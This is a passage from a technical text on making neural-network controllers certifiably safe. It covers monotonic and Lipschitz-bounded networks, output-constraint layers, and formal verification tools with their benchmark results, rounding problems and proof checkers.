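The scheme depends on several unproven assumptions. One is that the sensors report the state of the engine and its surroundings correctly and without delay. If a faulty sensor falsely signalled an imminent collision, the system could reduce the surge margin for no reason. Fixed limits would not react to such a signal.

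The search for a remedy may also take too long. Kurd and colleagues give the example of a shaft that is turning too fast. While the system looks for a remedy, the turbine blades may pass their temperature limit, and the remedy is then out of date. As a hypothetical example, if the system tests 2,000 candidates and the model needs a tenth of a second for each, the search takes 200 seconds, which is too long if a collision is 20 seconds away. Solutions prepared in advance would shorten the search, but there may not be one close enough to the actual emergency.

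Ranking the risks can also go wrong. Kurd and colleagues considered a method in which goals at one level take priority over goals at the next, which works well when the order is clear. If applied strictly, the method could allow a large increase in the risk of blade failure for a tiny gain in thrust, because avoiding the collision ranks higher. They acknowledged that conflicts could arise when several risks are high at once, and left detailed models and other parts of the control system to resolve them.

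The scheme gives up much of what made SCANN attractive for certification. An assessor can check the limits of 15 to 25 and 55 to 65 with a few lines of arithmetic before the engine flies. If software chooses new limits in flight, the assessor has to trust that software. One compromise would be to analyse a separate set of limits for each foreseeable emergency and let the system choose only among those. Kurd and colleagues rejected a similar approach that used ready-made controllers, because a real emergency might match none of them. Their objection to its inflexibility is fair, but an assessor could at least examine every controller.

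The safety case depends mostly on the engine model, because the system uses it to decide which new rules are safe. Kurd and colleagues warned that even very small changes in the engine could make the model much less accurate, and the scheme is meant for engines that have just changed unexpectedly. They suggested using machine learning to update the model in flight. The safety case for the learning controllers would then depend on another learning component, which would need its own safety case.

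## Constraints built into modern networks

SCANN gets its guarantees from limits on the numbers in a small set of fuzzy rules. Ordinary networks have no readable rules to limit, but engineers can restrict their arithmetic so that a chosen property holds whatever weights training produces. Three kinds of restriction are common. A monotonic network's output can only rise, or only fall, as a chosen input rises. A Lipschitz-bounded network's output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. An output-constraint layer maps the network's raw output to a permitted value.

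### Monotonic networks

If nothing else changes, raising the thrust demand should never reduce the fuel flow. The small fuel network described earlier breaks this rule. At a temperature of 0.2, a pilot who pushed the lever slightly forward from idle, raising the demand from 0 to 0.1, would reduce the flow from 0.4 to 0.3, because the second hidden neuron multiplies thrust by −1.

The oldest remedy is to forbid negative weights wherever the thrust demand has an effect. In the first layer, the weights on thrust must be zero or more, while those on temperature can have either sign. In later layers, every weight must be zero or more. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) includes a short proof for a single input. If the input rises, no sum in the first layer falls. A larger sum never gives a smaller ReLU output, so no neuron's output falls either.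 The next layer multiplies those outputs by weights of zero or more, so its sums cannot fall, and the same reasoning applies through the last layer.

Training can make a network's weights negative. To prevent this, the program can train an unconstrained parameter $v$ and use $v^2$ as the weight. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) does this in a medical network that estimates the probability that an event has happened to a patient by a given time. That probability must be monotonic in time, since an event that has happened by year four has also happened by year five.

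*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that checking an ordinary network for monotonicity after training is as hard as checking its robustness to disturbed inputs, and concludes that building monotonicity into the network is a reasonable response.

Non-negative weights have the unwelcome side effect of restricting a network of plain ReLU neurons to convex functions, whose graphs can bend only upwards. A ReLU is convex because it is flat and then rises. Adding convex functions together with non-negative weights gives another convex function, and the result stays convex after passing through another ReLU.

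Many control schedules are not convex. The Spey engine's inlet vanes, for example, move only while the shaft speed is between 78 and 91 per cent of full speed. A convex network that matched the schedule at those two speeds would have to keep rising above 91 per cent at least as steeply as its average rise between them, so at full speed it would command at least 169 per cent of the vanes' travel.

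Older designs avoided this by replacing the ReLU with an S-shaped curve, which is flat at both ends. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, point out two drawbacks. Training can stall on the flat parts, where the slope is almost zero, and the network's output can never leave a fixed range, even if the trend in the data continues beyond it. They showed that it is enough to alternate the ReLU with its mirror image, $\min(0, s)$, which rises and then goes flat. If $n$ measures how far the shaft speed has risen from 78 towards 91 per cent, the vane schedule is

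$$1 + \min\big(0,\ \max(0, n) - 1\big)$$

This gives 0 when $n$ is below 0, $n$ when it is between 0 and 1, and 1 when it is above 1. No multiplier in the formula is negative. Sartor and colleagues proved that three hidden layers that alternate in this way can fit any finite set of points from a monotonic function.

Another way to write the same schedule is

$$1 - \max\big(0,\ 1 - \max(0, n)\big)$$

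This version uses only the ReLU and has two negative multipliers, which cancel each other's effect on direction. A network with an even number of layers and no positive weights is therefore monotonic too. With at least four layers it can approximate any monotonic function, which a ReLU network with no negative weights cannot do. In the final design, training determines the sign of each weight. A positive weight multiplies $\max(0, s)$ and a negative weight multiplies $\max(0, -s)$, so in both cases the result never falls as $s$ rises.

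Sartor and colleagues compared this design with eight other monotonic methods. On a heart disease dataset with 13 facts about each patient, two of which had a required direction of effect, the design classified 94 per cent of test cases correctly. The next best method reached 90 per cent, and a simple network with non-negative weights and S-shaped activations reached 89 per cent. The lead was smaller on the other datasets used to test all the methods. The comparison does not include an unconstrained network, so it gives little indication of how much accuracy is lost by guaranteeing monotonicity.

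### What the right direction is worth

A model trained in the ordinary way can score well and still get the direction of an input's effect wrong. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, used the records of 85,432 prostate cancer patients to predict whether each would be alive ten years after treatment. Doctors expect that, all else being equal, a more advanced stage never improves a patient's prospects. A neural network and a model built from many decision trees, trained on the same data, both violated this expectation, but in different ways. The researchers surveyed clinicians about which factors should have a fixed direction of effect and built the answers into the tree model, which then performed as well as before.

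Getting the direction of an effect wrong would mislead a doctor in that study, but in automatic treatment the error could itself be a hazard. *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) notes that a statistical model fitted to patients' glucose readings can break the rule that insulin lowers glucose. A dosing system that relied on such a model might respond to dangerously low glucose by giving more insulin.

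In aviation, a neural network can estimate an aircraft's braking distance in place of an approved physics model that is too slow and too large to run on board. Vidot, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022) studied such a network in *Formal Monotony Analysis of Neural Networks with Mixed Inputs* and considered monotonicity very important for its safety. Monotonicity is useful here, but safety requires the network to overestimate the distance, which is the guarantee sought in *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022), a presentation from Airbus.

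Suppose the approved model gives a distance of 1,600 metres on a dry runway and 2,000 on a wet one, and the network gives 1,300 and 1,700. The network correctly gives a longer distance for the wet runway, but both its figures are 300 metres too short, and a pilot who relied on them could run off the end of the runway.

Monotonicity can still make the required property easier to prove. Suppose both the network's estimate and the approved model's distance rise with the aircraft's weight. If the network's estimate at 60 tonnes is at least the approved distance at 61 tonnes, this one comparison proves that the network's estimate is long enough for every weight in between.

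*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning on a large scale. Its network scores each state of a system rather than controlling the system, and the score serves as a proof of safety called a barrier certificate. Starting states have low scores and unsafe states have high ones. In the simplest version, a state scoring below a threshold is always followed by another below it, so the system can never become unsafe.

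Checking such a score on a grid is impractical for large systems. With 1,000 variables, even two values for each would give about $10^{301}$ points. But if the system and the score are both monotonic, no state in a box can lead to a higher score than the box's top corner does. Alavi and colleagues certified a simulated traffic network with 1,000 variables and an oscillator network with 13,659.

The theorem requires that if a state is unsafe, any state in which every variable is higher is also unsafe. Traffic jams meet this condition, but fuel flow as it stands does not, because too little fuel puts out the flame and too much causes surge.

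Monotonicity also does not prevent several kinds of failure. The rule against negative weights still allows large ones, such as 20, so the output can jump. A controller stuck at 0.4 is monotonic too, because its flow never falls when demand rises. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) acknowledges another gap in its model, which estimates how long a jet engine will last. The design keeps the estimates monotonic and within a declared range, under conditions much like SCANN's, but it cannot help with a failure that the model's rules do not detect.

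### Lipschitz-bounded networks

A limit on steepness deals with jumps. A function $f$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if, for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

The bars mean Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squares. Engineers can calculate a value of $L$ for a network from its layers. Each layer has a norm, the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a change in its inputs. The norms in the small fuel network are 2.62 for the first layer and 1.80 for the second. Between them, the ReLU never stretches anything, because two sums that differ by 0.3 give outputs that differ by at most 0.3. A change of length $d$ in the inputs therefore becomes at most $2.62d$ after the first layer, and at the output the constant is at most

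$$1.80 \times 2.62 \approx 4.7$$

The same calculation for the altered network, with its weight of 20, gives about 36. It would therefore exceed a limit of 5, although it passed the same tests as the original with full coverage.

The product usually overestimates the network's steepest slope. In the original network, that slope is 3.35, which is less than the product because the change that the first layer stretches most is not the one that the second layer stretches most. The gap tends to grow with depth. Ten layers, each with a norm of 2, give a bound of 1,024, even if the network's steepest slope is far lower.

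Designers therefore usually build networks in which every layer has a norm of at most 1, so that the product is also at most 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) reviews the ways of doing this. The simplest is to divide each layer's weights by their norm whenever the network uses them. Other methods allow only weights that rotate a change in the input without stretching it. Penalizing large norms during training is easier, but it only brings the weights close to the limit, so it gives no strict guarantee.

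### The certified radius of a classifier

For a network that sorts inputs into classes, $L$ gives a distance within which the answer cannot change. Suppose a network that reads airport signs gives a score of 0.8 to "no entry" and 0.2 to the runner-up. The margin is 0.6. If the input moves by a distance $r$, the list of scores moves by at most $Lr$. The most damaging way to use up that movement is to lower the winning score and raise the runner-up by the same amount, $Lr/\sqrt{2}$ each. This narrows the gap by $\sqrt{2}\,Lr$, so the two scores cannot meet until

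$$r = \frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,L} = \frac{0.6}{\sqrt{2} \times 1} \approx 0.42$$

At that distance, one score could have fallen by 0.3 and the other risen by 0.3. The calculation takes one run of the network, so a system could do it for every image during operation.

A large margin guarantees little robustness unless $L$ is known. Brau and colleagues give an example with one small photograph, on which an ordinary network, ResNet-56, had a margin of 10.2, yet a change of about 0.07 altered its answer. On the same photograph, a network with $L = 1$ had a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

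Whether 0.42 is a useful distance depends on the hazard. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A change of 0.42 spread evenly across them alters each number by less than 0.008, or about two of the 255 brightness steps on a screen. But a white sticker on a black patch of four by four pixels is a change of 6.9, sixteen times the radius. The certificate covers faint noise and carefully hidden tampering. In a hazard analysis of an aircraft camera, glare, fog and dirt would matter more, and these are usually far larger changes.

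Brau and colleagues also stress that a certificate shows only that an answer is stable, and a stable answer can still be wrong. If the network fails to detect a no-entry sign with high confidence in its answer, the certificate guarantees that it will also miss the sign in slightly altered versions of the image.

The software that calculates the radius can also be wrong. Brau and colleagues describe a program that certified 98.42 per cent of a set of handwritten digits at a distance of 1.58, but researchers found that changes within that distance altered the answer more often than the program's result allowed. They also warn that a common method of estimating a layer's norm approaches the true value from below. If the true $L$ is 1.1 and the program stops at 1.0, it reports a radius of 0.42 when only 0.39 is justified.

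Another limitation concerns transformers, the networks behind modern language models. Their attention layers multiply parts of the input by each other, so the steepness of these layers has no upper limit. Researchers have built modified versions with limited steepness, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of older image networks.

### Steepness limits in controllers

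The property suits a controller better than a camera. It directly rules out a jump in output after a small change in input, and it limits the damage from some sensor faults. In the earlier example of a stuck temperature sensor, an error of 0.2 in the reading raised the fuel flow by 0.3. With $L = 1$, the flow could have changed by at most 0.2, whatever the cause of the wrong reading. Urban's lecture slides, *Static Analysis for Machine Learning*, relate stability and safety properties of networks to Kurd and Kelly's criteria G3 and G4.

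A single constant applies the same limit to every input, however. If $L = 1$ stops the network overreacting to temperature, it also stops the fuel flow rising faster than the thrust demand. Engineers can rescale the inputs to allow more response to one than to another, but they then have to justify the scales. A limit on steepness also does not rule out the stuck controller, whose constant is zero.

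For voltage control in electricity grids, monotonicity and a steepness limit together give the guarantee that safety requires. Devices such as solar inverters can steady the local voltage by supplying or absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. If they react too strongly, the voltage can swing up and down.

Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, proved that the grid settles at a single steady state if two conditions hold. First, the controllers as a group must supply less reactive power as voltages rise. Second, at each step they must move only a fraction $\epsilon$ of the way towards the network's recommended output, where

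$$\epsilon < \min\left\{1,\ \frac{2}{1 + L^2\,\|X\|^2}\right\}$$

Here $L$ is the steepness of the controllers and $\|X\|$ measures how strongly reactive power affects voltage. Steeper controllers must take smaller steps. If $L = 4$ and $\|X\| = 0.5$, for example, each step must cover less than 40 per cent of the distance.

Yuan and colleagues build their controllers from networks that are convex by design. Convexity was a problem for the vane schedule, but it is useful here because the slope of a convex function never decreases. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) describes how to use that slope as a monotonic network.

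They tested the controllers in simulation, using operating data from a small grid on a university campus in San Diego. The proof assumes a simplified, linear model of the grid. For the full model, it guarantees only that the grid returns to its steady state after small enough disturbances, and they have not yet worked out how small. Even so, the theorem covers the whole loop of controller and grid, and fuzzy engine control lacked such a theorem.

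### Output-constraint layers

The simplest output constraint is a box, which gives each output a lower and an upper limit. The layer enforces it by projection, replacing any value outside the limits with the nearest value inside them. If the fuel flow must be between 0.08 and 1, a raw output of 1.3 becomes 1 and one of 0.05 becomes 0.08. A controller stuck at 0.4 would still satisfy this constraint, even though its output no longer responds to its inputs.

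The limits can also depend on the input. Hazard analysis of the two-rule controller described earlier gave a band of permitted flows, from $15 + 40n$ to $25 + 40n$ per cent at a thrust demand of $n$. A projection layer can impose this band on any network. If the raw output is stuck at 40 per cent, the layer raises it to 47 when the demand is 0.8 and lowers it to 33 when the demand is 0.2. The flow then follows the demand except in the middle quarter of the demand range, where 40 per cent is permitted.

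A band like this comes closer than the other constraints in this section to what a hazard analysis would require, because it specifies which outputs are safe in which situation. It is weaker than SCANN in that it does not restrict the slope, whereas SCANN's limits on its rules did. If the raw output jumps from 0 to 100 per cent, the final output can still jump by 10 percentage points, from the bottom of the band to the top.

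Some hazards depend on a combination of outputs. Suppose a network sets both the fuel flow $y_1$ and the opening of the exhaust nozzle $y_2$, and the engine is safe from surge only if $y_1 - y_2 \le 0.2$. A raw output of 0.9 and 0.5 breaks this rule, although each value may be acceptable by itself. For a linear inequality $a \cdot y \le b$, where $a \cdot y$ is a weighted sum of the outputs, the nearest permitted point is

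$$y' = y - \frac{\max(0,\ a \cdot y - b)}{\|a\|^2}\,a$$

Here $a = (1, -1)$, the excess is 0.2 and $\|a\|^2 = 2$. The layer therefore subtracts 0.1 from the fuel flow and adds 0.1 to the nozzle opening, which gives 0.8 and 0.6.

Correcting an output to satisfy one inequality can violate another. If the nozzle cannot open beyond 0.55, for example, the corrected output is not permitted. Reducing the opening to 0.55 breaks the first rule again, because $0.8 - 0.55 = 0.25$. The nearest point that satisfies both rules is the corner where their boundaries meet, at 0.75 and 0.55.

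*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds such points by trying combinations of the rules. For each combination, the layer calculates a point where those rules are exactly at their limits. It discards the points that break any other rule and takes the nearest of the rest. Ten rules and two outputs give 55 combinations, but the number grows quickly as outputs and rules increase. A second network can shift the candidate points along a boundary, so training can find a permitted output that suits the task better than the nearest one.

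They tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles. Although an obstacle is not itself a linear inequality, a limit on how fast the robot approaches it can be. If the robot is heading straight for a wall, the rule might be that its speed in metres per second must not exceed its distance from the wall in metres. At half a metre, its top speed is half a metre per second, so it slows down as it approaches and never reaches the wall. They compared the method with, among others, a network trained with penalties for breaking the rules and HardNet, an earlier projection layer that cannot guarantee its results when there are more rules than outputs.

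| Method | Rules broken | Cost (distance from goal and control effort) | Computing time for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties in training | 2.6% | 438,000 | 43 ms |
| HardNet with penalties | 2.6% | 451,000 | 1,159 ms |
| CAffNet | 0% | 862,000 | 1,563 ms |

The costs are hard to compare, because the first two robots hit obstacles. In a more informative trial, Zhao, Lee and colleagues trained a network without the projection layer and added it afterwards. The robot broke no rules but got stuck near an obstacle and never reached the goal, so the network has to learn with the layer in place.

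### Where projection breaks down

Projection works best when the permitted set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. *Pinet* (2025) projects outputs onto convex sets that can change with the input. If the convex set is fixed, moving two outputs to their nearest permitted points never increases the distance between them, so the layer adds no jumps.

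If the allowed set has a gap, a layer that moves each raw command to the nearest allowed value can turn a small change into a large jump. Suppose an engine must avoid shaft speeds between 40 and 50 per cent because they make the blades vibrate. A raw command of 44.9 goes to 40, while 45.1 goes to 50, so a change of 0.2 in the input becomes a jump of 10 in the output. Such jumps are one of the failures that constraints are supposed to prevent. CAffNet can also produce sudden changes when two candidate points are equally near, although Zhao, Lee and colleagues report a proof that the robot still stays in its safe region.

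Curved limits cause another difficulty, because there is often no formula for the nearest permitted point. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the curve with a straight line that matches it near the current output, moves the output towards that line, and repeats. Under certain conditions on the constraints, this brings the output as close to the permitted set as the designer wishes. The designer would have to set the limit slightly inside the true one to allow for the remaining error, and the safety case would have to show that the repetitions finish before the controller's deadline.

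Building in one property can also undo another. *Physics-Constrained Neural ODEs for Learning Traffic Dynamics and Trajectories* (2026) describes a model of how traffic slows as a road fills up. On an empty road the speed must equal the free-flowing speed $v$, and on a full road it must be zero. For a density $\rho$ between 0 and 1, this formula guarantees both, whatever the network's output $\phi$:

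$$\rho(1-\rho)\,\phi + (1-\rho)\,v$$

But with $v = 100$ km/h, $\rho = 0.1$ and $\phi = 200$, the speed is 108 km/h, so traffic would speed up as the road began to fill. Making $\phi$ monotonic does not solve the problem, because the formula multiplies $\phi$ by a factor that rises and then falls.

Zhao, Lee and colleagues warn that their guarantee covers only the specified constraints, and does not show that the list is complete or that the model of the system is accurate. The guarantee also assumes that at least one permitted output exists for every input. Suppose that at some altitude an engine needs a fuel flow of at least 8 per cent to keep its flame lit and at most 6 per cent to avoid surge. No layer can satisfy both limits, so the engineers would have to change the engine or exclude that altitude from the operational domain.

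## Proving properties of a finished network

All the constraints described so far shape a network before or during training. Engineers can also take an ordinary network after training and try to prove that its particular weights have the property they need. In general form, as Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) put it in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, the task is to show that a network $f$ gives an acceptable output for every input in a chosen set:

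$$x \in X \implies f(x) \in Y$$

Here $X$ is the set of inputs and $Y$ the set of acceptable outputs. A counterexample is an input in $X$ whose output lies outside $Y$, and a single one disproves the claim. For example, the small fuel network described earlier violates the requirement that the flow never exceed 1, a fully open valve, because it commands a flow of 2.35 at full thrust in the coldest air ($x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$). Running the network once confirms this. Showing that no counterexample exists is much harder, because $X$ usually contains too many inputs to try.

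### From rough bounds to a proof

Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ -x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

Suppose $y$ must never exceed 1.5. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, then $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 1. Adding the two ranges puts $y$ between 0 and 2, which is not enough to prove the requirement.

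The requirement is true, though, because the output is $|x|$, which never exceeds 1. Interval arithmetic overestimates the maximum output because it treats the two neurons as independent, when both depend on the same $x$. It allows for $h_1 = 1$, which happens only at $x = 1$, together with $h_2 = 1$, which happens only at $x = -1$.

Splitting the inputs at $x = 0$ gives the true range. For $x$ between −1 and 0, the first neuron is off and the second gives between 0 and 1, so $y$ is between 0 and 1. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the second neuron is off and the first gives between 0 and 1, so $y$ is again between 0 and 1. The two halves cover every input, which proves the bound for the whole input range.

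Bound propagation is a more careful way of calculating ranges. It carries straight-line formulas through the layers, so it keeps some of the connection between neurons. Suppose a neuron's sum $s$ can be anywhere from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$. The graph of the ReLU then has a corner, and a straight line drawn between its two ends lies on or above it everywhere. Gokavarapu (2025) uses this standard bound in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*:

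$$\max(0,\ s) \le \frac{u\,(s - l)}{u - l}$$

In the example, $l = -1$ and $u = 1$ for both neurons, so $h_1 \le (x+1)/2$ and $h_2 \le (1-x)/2$. Adding these bounds cancels $x$ and gives $y \le 1$, which proves the requirement without splitting.

Straight lines are not always good enough. Consider a ramp that rises and then levels off, like the schedule for the engine's inlet vanes:

$$y = \max(0,\ x) - \max(0,\ x - 0.5)$$

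The output never exceeds 0.5, but bound propagation can only show that $y \le 0.75$, because at $x = 0.5$ the line above the first neuron is at 0.75 while the second neuron may still be 0. If the requirement is $y \le 0.6$, the tool has to split the problem into two cases. For $x$ below 0, both neurons are off and $y = 0$. For $x$ above 0, the first neuron equals $x$, so its line is exact and the bound drops to 0.5.

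Branch and bound automates this. The tool calculates bounds for the whole of $X$. If they are inconclusive, it splits the problem, either by dividing the inputs or by treating a neuron's "on" and "off" cases separately, and calculates new bounds for each part. It drops every part it can prove safe and splits the rest again, until nothing is left or it finds a counterexample. Only neurons that are on for some inputs in $X$ and off for others may need splitting, and each can double the number of cases. With 300 such neurons, the worst case is $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ cases, so the method depends on good bounds to discard most of them early.

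Exact solvers turn the network into a set of equations and inequalities in which each ReLU is a choice: either the output equals the sum and the sum is at least 0, or the output is 0 and the sum is at most 0. The solver adds the condition that the requirement fails and looks for a solution. Once it has fixed every choice, only linear inequalities remain, which computers solve quickly. According to Gokavarapu, exact methods always reach an answer in principle but can have too many cases to check, while methods that rely on bounds alone cope with larger networks but sometimes have to answer "unknown". The leading tools now combine the two approaches.

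### How hard the problem is

Verifying ReLU networks against the usual kinds of requirement is NP-complete. Counterexamples are quick to check, but a method that found them quickly in every network would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

One of those is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Manino has written verification problems that encode 3-SAT puzzles. Each input of the network stands for one variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. One output reaches 1 only if every condition holds, and another becomes positive if any input is a fraction. Finding a counterexample therefore means solving the puzzle.

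NP-completeness does not mean that verification must take exponential time. Many computer scientists did believe that 3-SAT needs exponential time, an assumption known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported in "The Exponential Time Refutation" on their blog, *Computational Complexity*. Aaronson (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time for $n$ variables as roughly

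$$e^{\,n/\sqrt{\log n}}$$

For a million variables, the square root is only about 4, so the number is still enormous. It also does not carry over directly to networks, because translating a network into 3-SAT can produce far more variables than the network has neurons. For now, what matters in practice is how well tools do on the networks people want to verify, which may not be the worst cases.

### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

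The best-known test case comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It has 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Each network takes five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One requirement is that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

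In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an exact solver, and used it to prove requirements of this kind. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear inequalities. It temporarily allows a neuron's output to differ from the value its input implies, then corrects the mismatch. It splits the problem into cases for a neuron only when repeated corrections fail. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some did not finish.

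Researchers have compared their tools every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The ACAS Xu benchmark now has 186 problems, each of which is to determine whether one network meets one requirement within 116 seconds. Three tools solved all of them, proving that the network meets the requirement in 139 cases and finding counterexamples in the other 47. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, took about two seconds on many of them. It combines bound propagation with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors.

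Thirteen tools took part, up from the seven reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94 per cent, proving 1,982 requirements and finding 1,182 counterexamples. That percentage somewhat overstates how well the tools perform, since nearly a third of the questions concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. Results vary considerably between individual benchmarks.

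| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Most answered by one tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 62 |
| Road-sign recognition | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 36 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 178 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

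Difficulty depends on more than the network's size. In some of the questions about VGG-16, only one pixel of the image may change, which leaves little to prove. For the road signs, all 36 answers were counterexamples, so no tool proved any requirement.

A new benchmark uses networks trained to be easier to verify. For each photograph, a verification tool must determine whether the network's answer stays correct if every colour value changes by up to a set amount. In an earlier test on one of these networks, the tool α,β-CROWN spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 photographs. The network classified 83.5 per cent correctly. The tool proved that 66.0 per cent stayed correct under changes of up to 2/255, about two brightness steps on a screen, and ran out of time on 6.6 per cent. The true share that stays correct is therefore between 66.0 and 72.6 per cent. For a wider version of the same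 network, the tool ran out of time on 14.3 per cent.

The competition used 60 of these questions, deliberately including 18 that α,β-CROWN had already failed to answer. α,β-CROWN answered 38 of the 60, the most of any tool, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. Vibecheck answered 33. The competition's time limits are seconds or minutes, while a company preparing a safety case could let a tool run for weeks. The extra time may help less than expected, though, because each split can double the work.

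On two small transformers that classify images, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 requirements held, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. Nobody knows the right answers for the other 77. ACT may be better at these networks, but its score doesn't establish this. The benchmark's organisers had removed the cases where they could find a counterexample, so a faulty tool that always answered "holds" would also have scored 200.

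### Rounding errors

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, which have unlimited precision. The computer that runs the network usually uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which are rounded to about seven significant digits. In this arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 is still 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1. Two chips that sum the same products of weights and inputs in different orders can therefore get different outputs from the same network.

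Rounding can break a property that holds by design. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, an activation function that divides $x$ by $|x| + 1$. With real numbers, a larger input never gives a smaller output. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994. The output of a network proved monotonic may thus decrease very slightly where it should increase.

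A fall of less than one ten-millionth will not hurt an engine, but small errors are dangerous when a requirement holds only narrowly. If the proved maximum equals the permitted maximum, any upward rounding error breaks the limit. Manino and colleagues note that these discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs that network verifiers produce. One remedy is to prove a slightly stricter limit than required, such as a maximum of 0.99 where 1 is allowed. The safety case must then show that rounding errors on the actual computer total less than 0.01.

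VNN-COMP changed its rules in 2026 because of this problem. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it broke the constraints by no more than a small tolerance. Suppose a network outputs its own input, which must be between 0 and 1, and the requirement is that the output not exceed 1. The requirement is true, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, an input of 1.00005 would count as a counterexample. One team could then prove the requirement while another disproved it, and both results would be correct under the rules.

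A counterexample's input must now lie exactly within the permitted set. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of standard software. If the output breaks the requirement, the tool that submitted the counterexample earns its points and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output only comes within 0.0001 of breaking it, the submitting tool still earns its points, but tools that claimed a proof are not penalised. Ladner and colleagues concede that the reference run is also subject to rounding, so cases very close to the boundary could come out differently on another machine.

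It would be more thorough to verify the program that actually runs. Tools for checking ordinary software take rounding into account, and Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 pieces of neural network code written in C, from single activation functions to networks of up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the right answers in advance, in some cases because they had tried every possible input to a small function, which is feasible for a function of one 32-bit number because it has only about 4.3 billion inputs. On average, the tools gave the right answer for 11 per cent of the tasks, a wrong answer for 3 per cent and no verdict on the rest, so about a fifth of their definite answers were wrong. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

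For now, an engineer must choose between tools that can verify a useful network in idealised arithmetic and tools that model the computer's actual arithmetic but rarely finish. The first kind is more practical, provided that the safety case includes a separate argument about rounding.

### Why the verifier needs a proof of its own

Verifiers are complicated programs and have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition had at least one result marked incorrect. Agate had 955, largely because of a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and α,β-CROWN had one. The count includes missing or invalid counterexamples, so it does not measure how often a tool declared an unsafe network safe. That is the dangerous mistake in a safety case, and it is harder to notice because an assessor can check a counterexample by running the network on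 it, but cannot check a bare verdict of "holds" this way.

A verifier can solve this by writing out its reasoning for a much simpler program to check. In the first example above, the claim was that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. Suppose a counterexample existed. It would have to satisfy three inequalities, two from the straight-line bounds and one from breaking the requirement:

$$h_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x \le \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}x \le \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad -h_1 - h_2 \le -1.5$$

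Adding the inequalities cancels everything on the left and gives $0 \le -0.5$, which is false, so no counterexample exists. In larger problems, the inequalities must be multiplied by different numbers before they cancel. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. Finding the multipliers may take the verifier hours, but the checker only has to multiply and add. If the verifier split the problem, the proof contains a list of multipliers for each part, and the checker also confirms that the parts cover all of $X$.

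*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced proofs of this kind for Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. If rounding led the verifier to a wrong verdict, the check fails and the user gets a warning. The first checker for Marabou was a C++ program, so users still had to trust unproven code, though less of it. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) describes a replacement written in Imandra, a language that lets programmers prove their code correct, along with a proof of the underlying mathematics.

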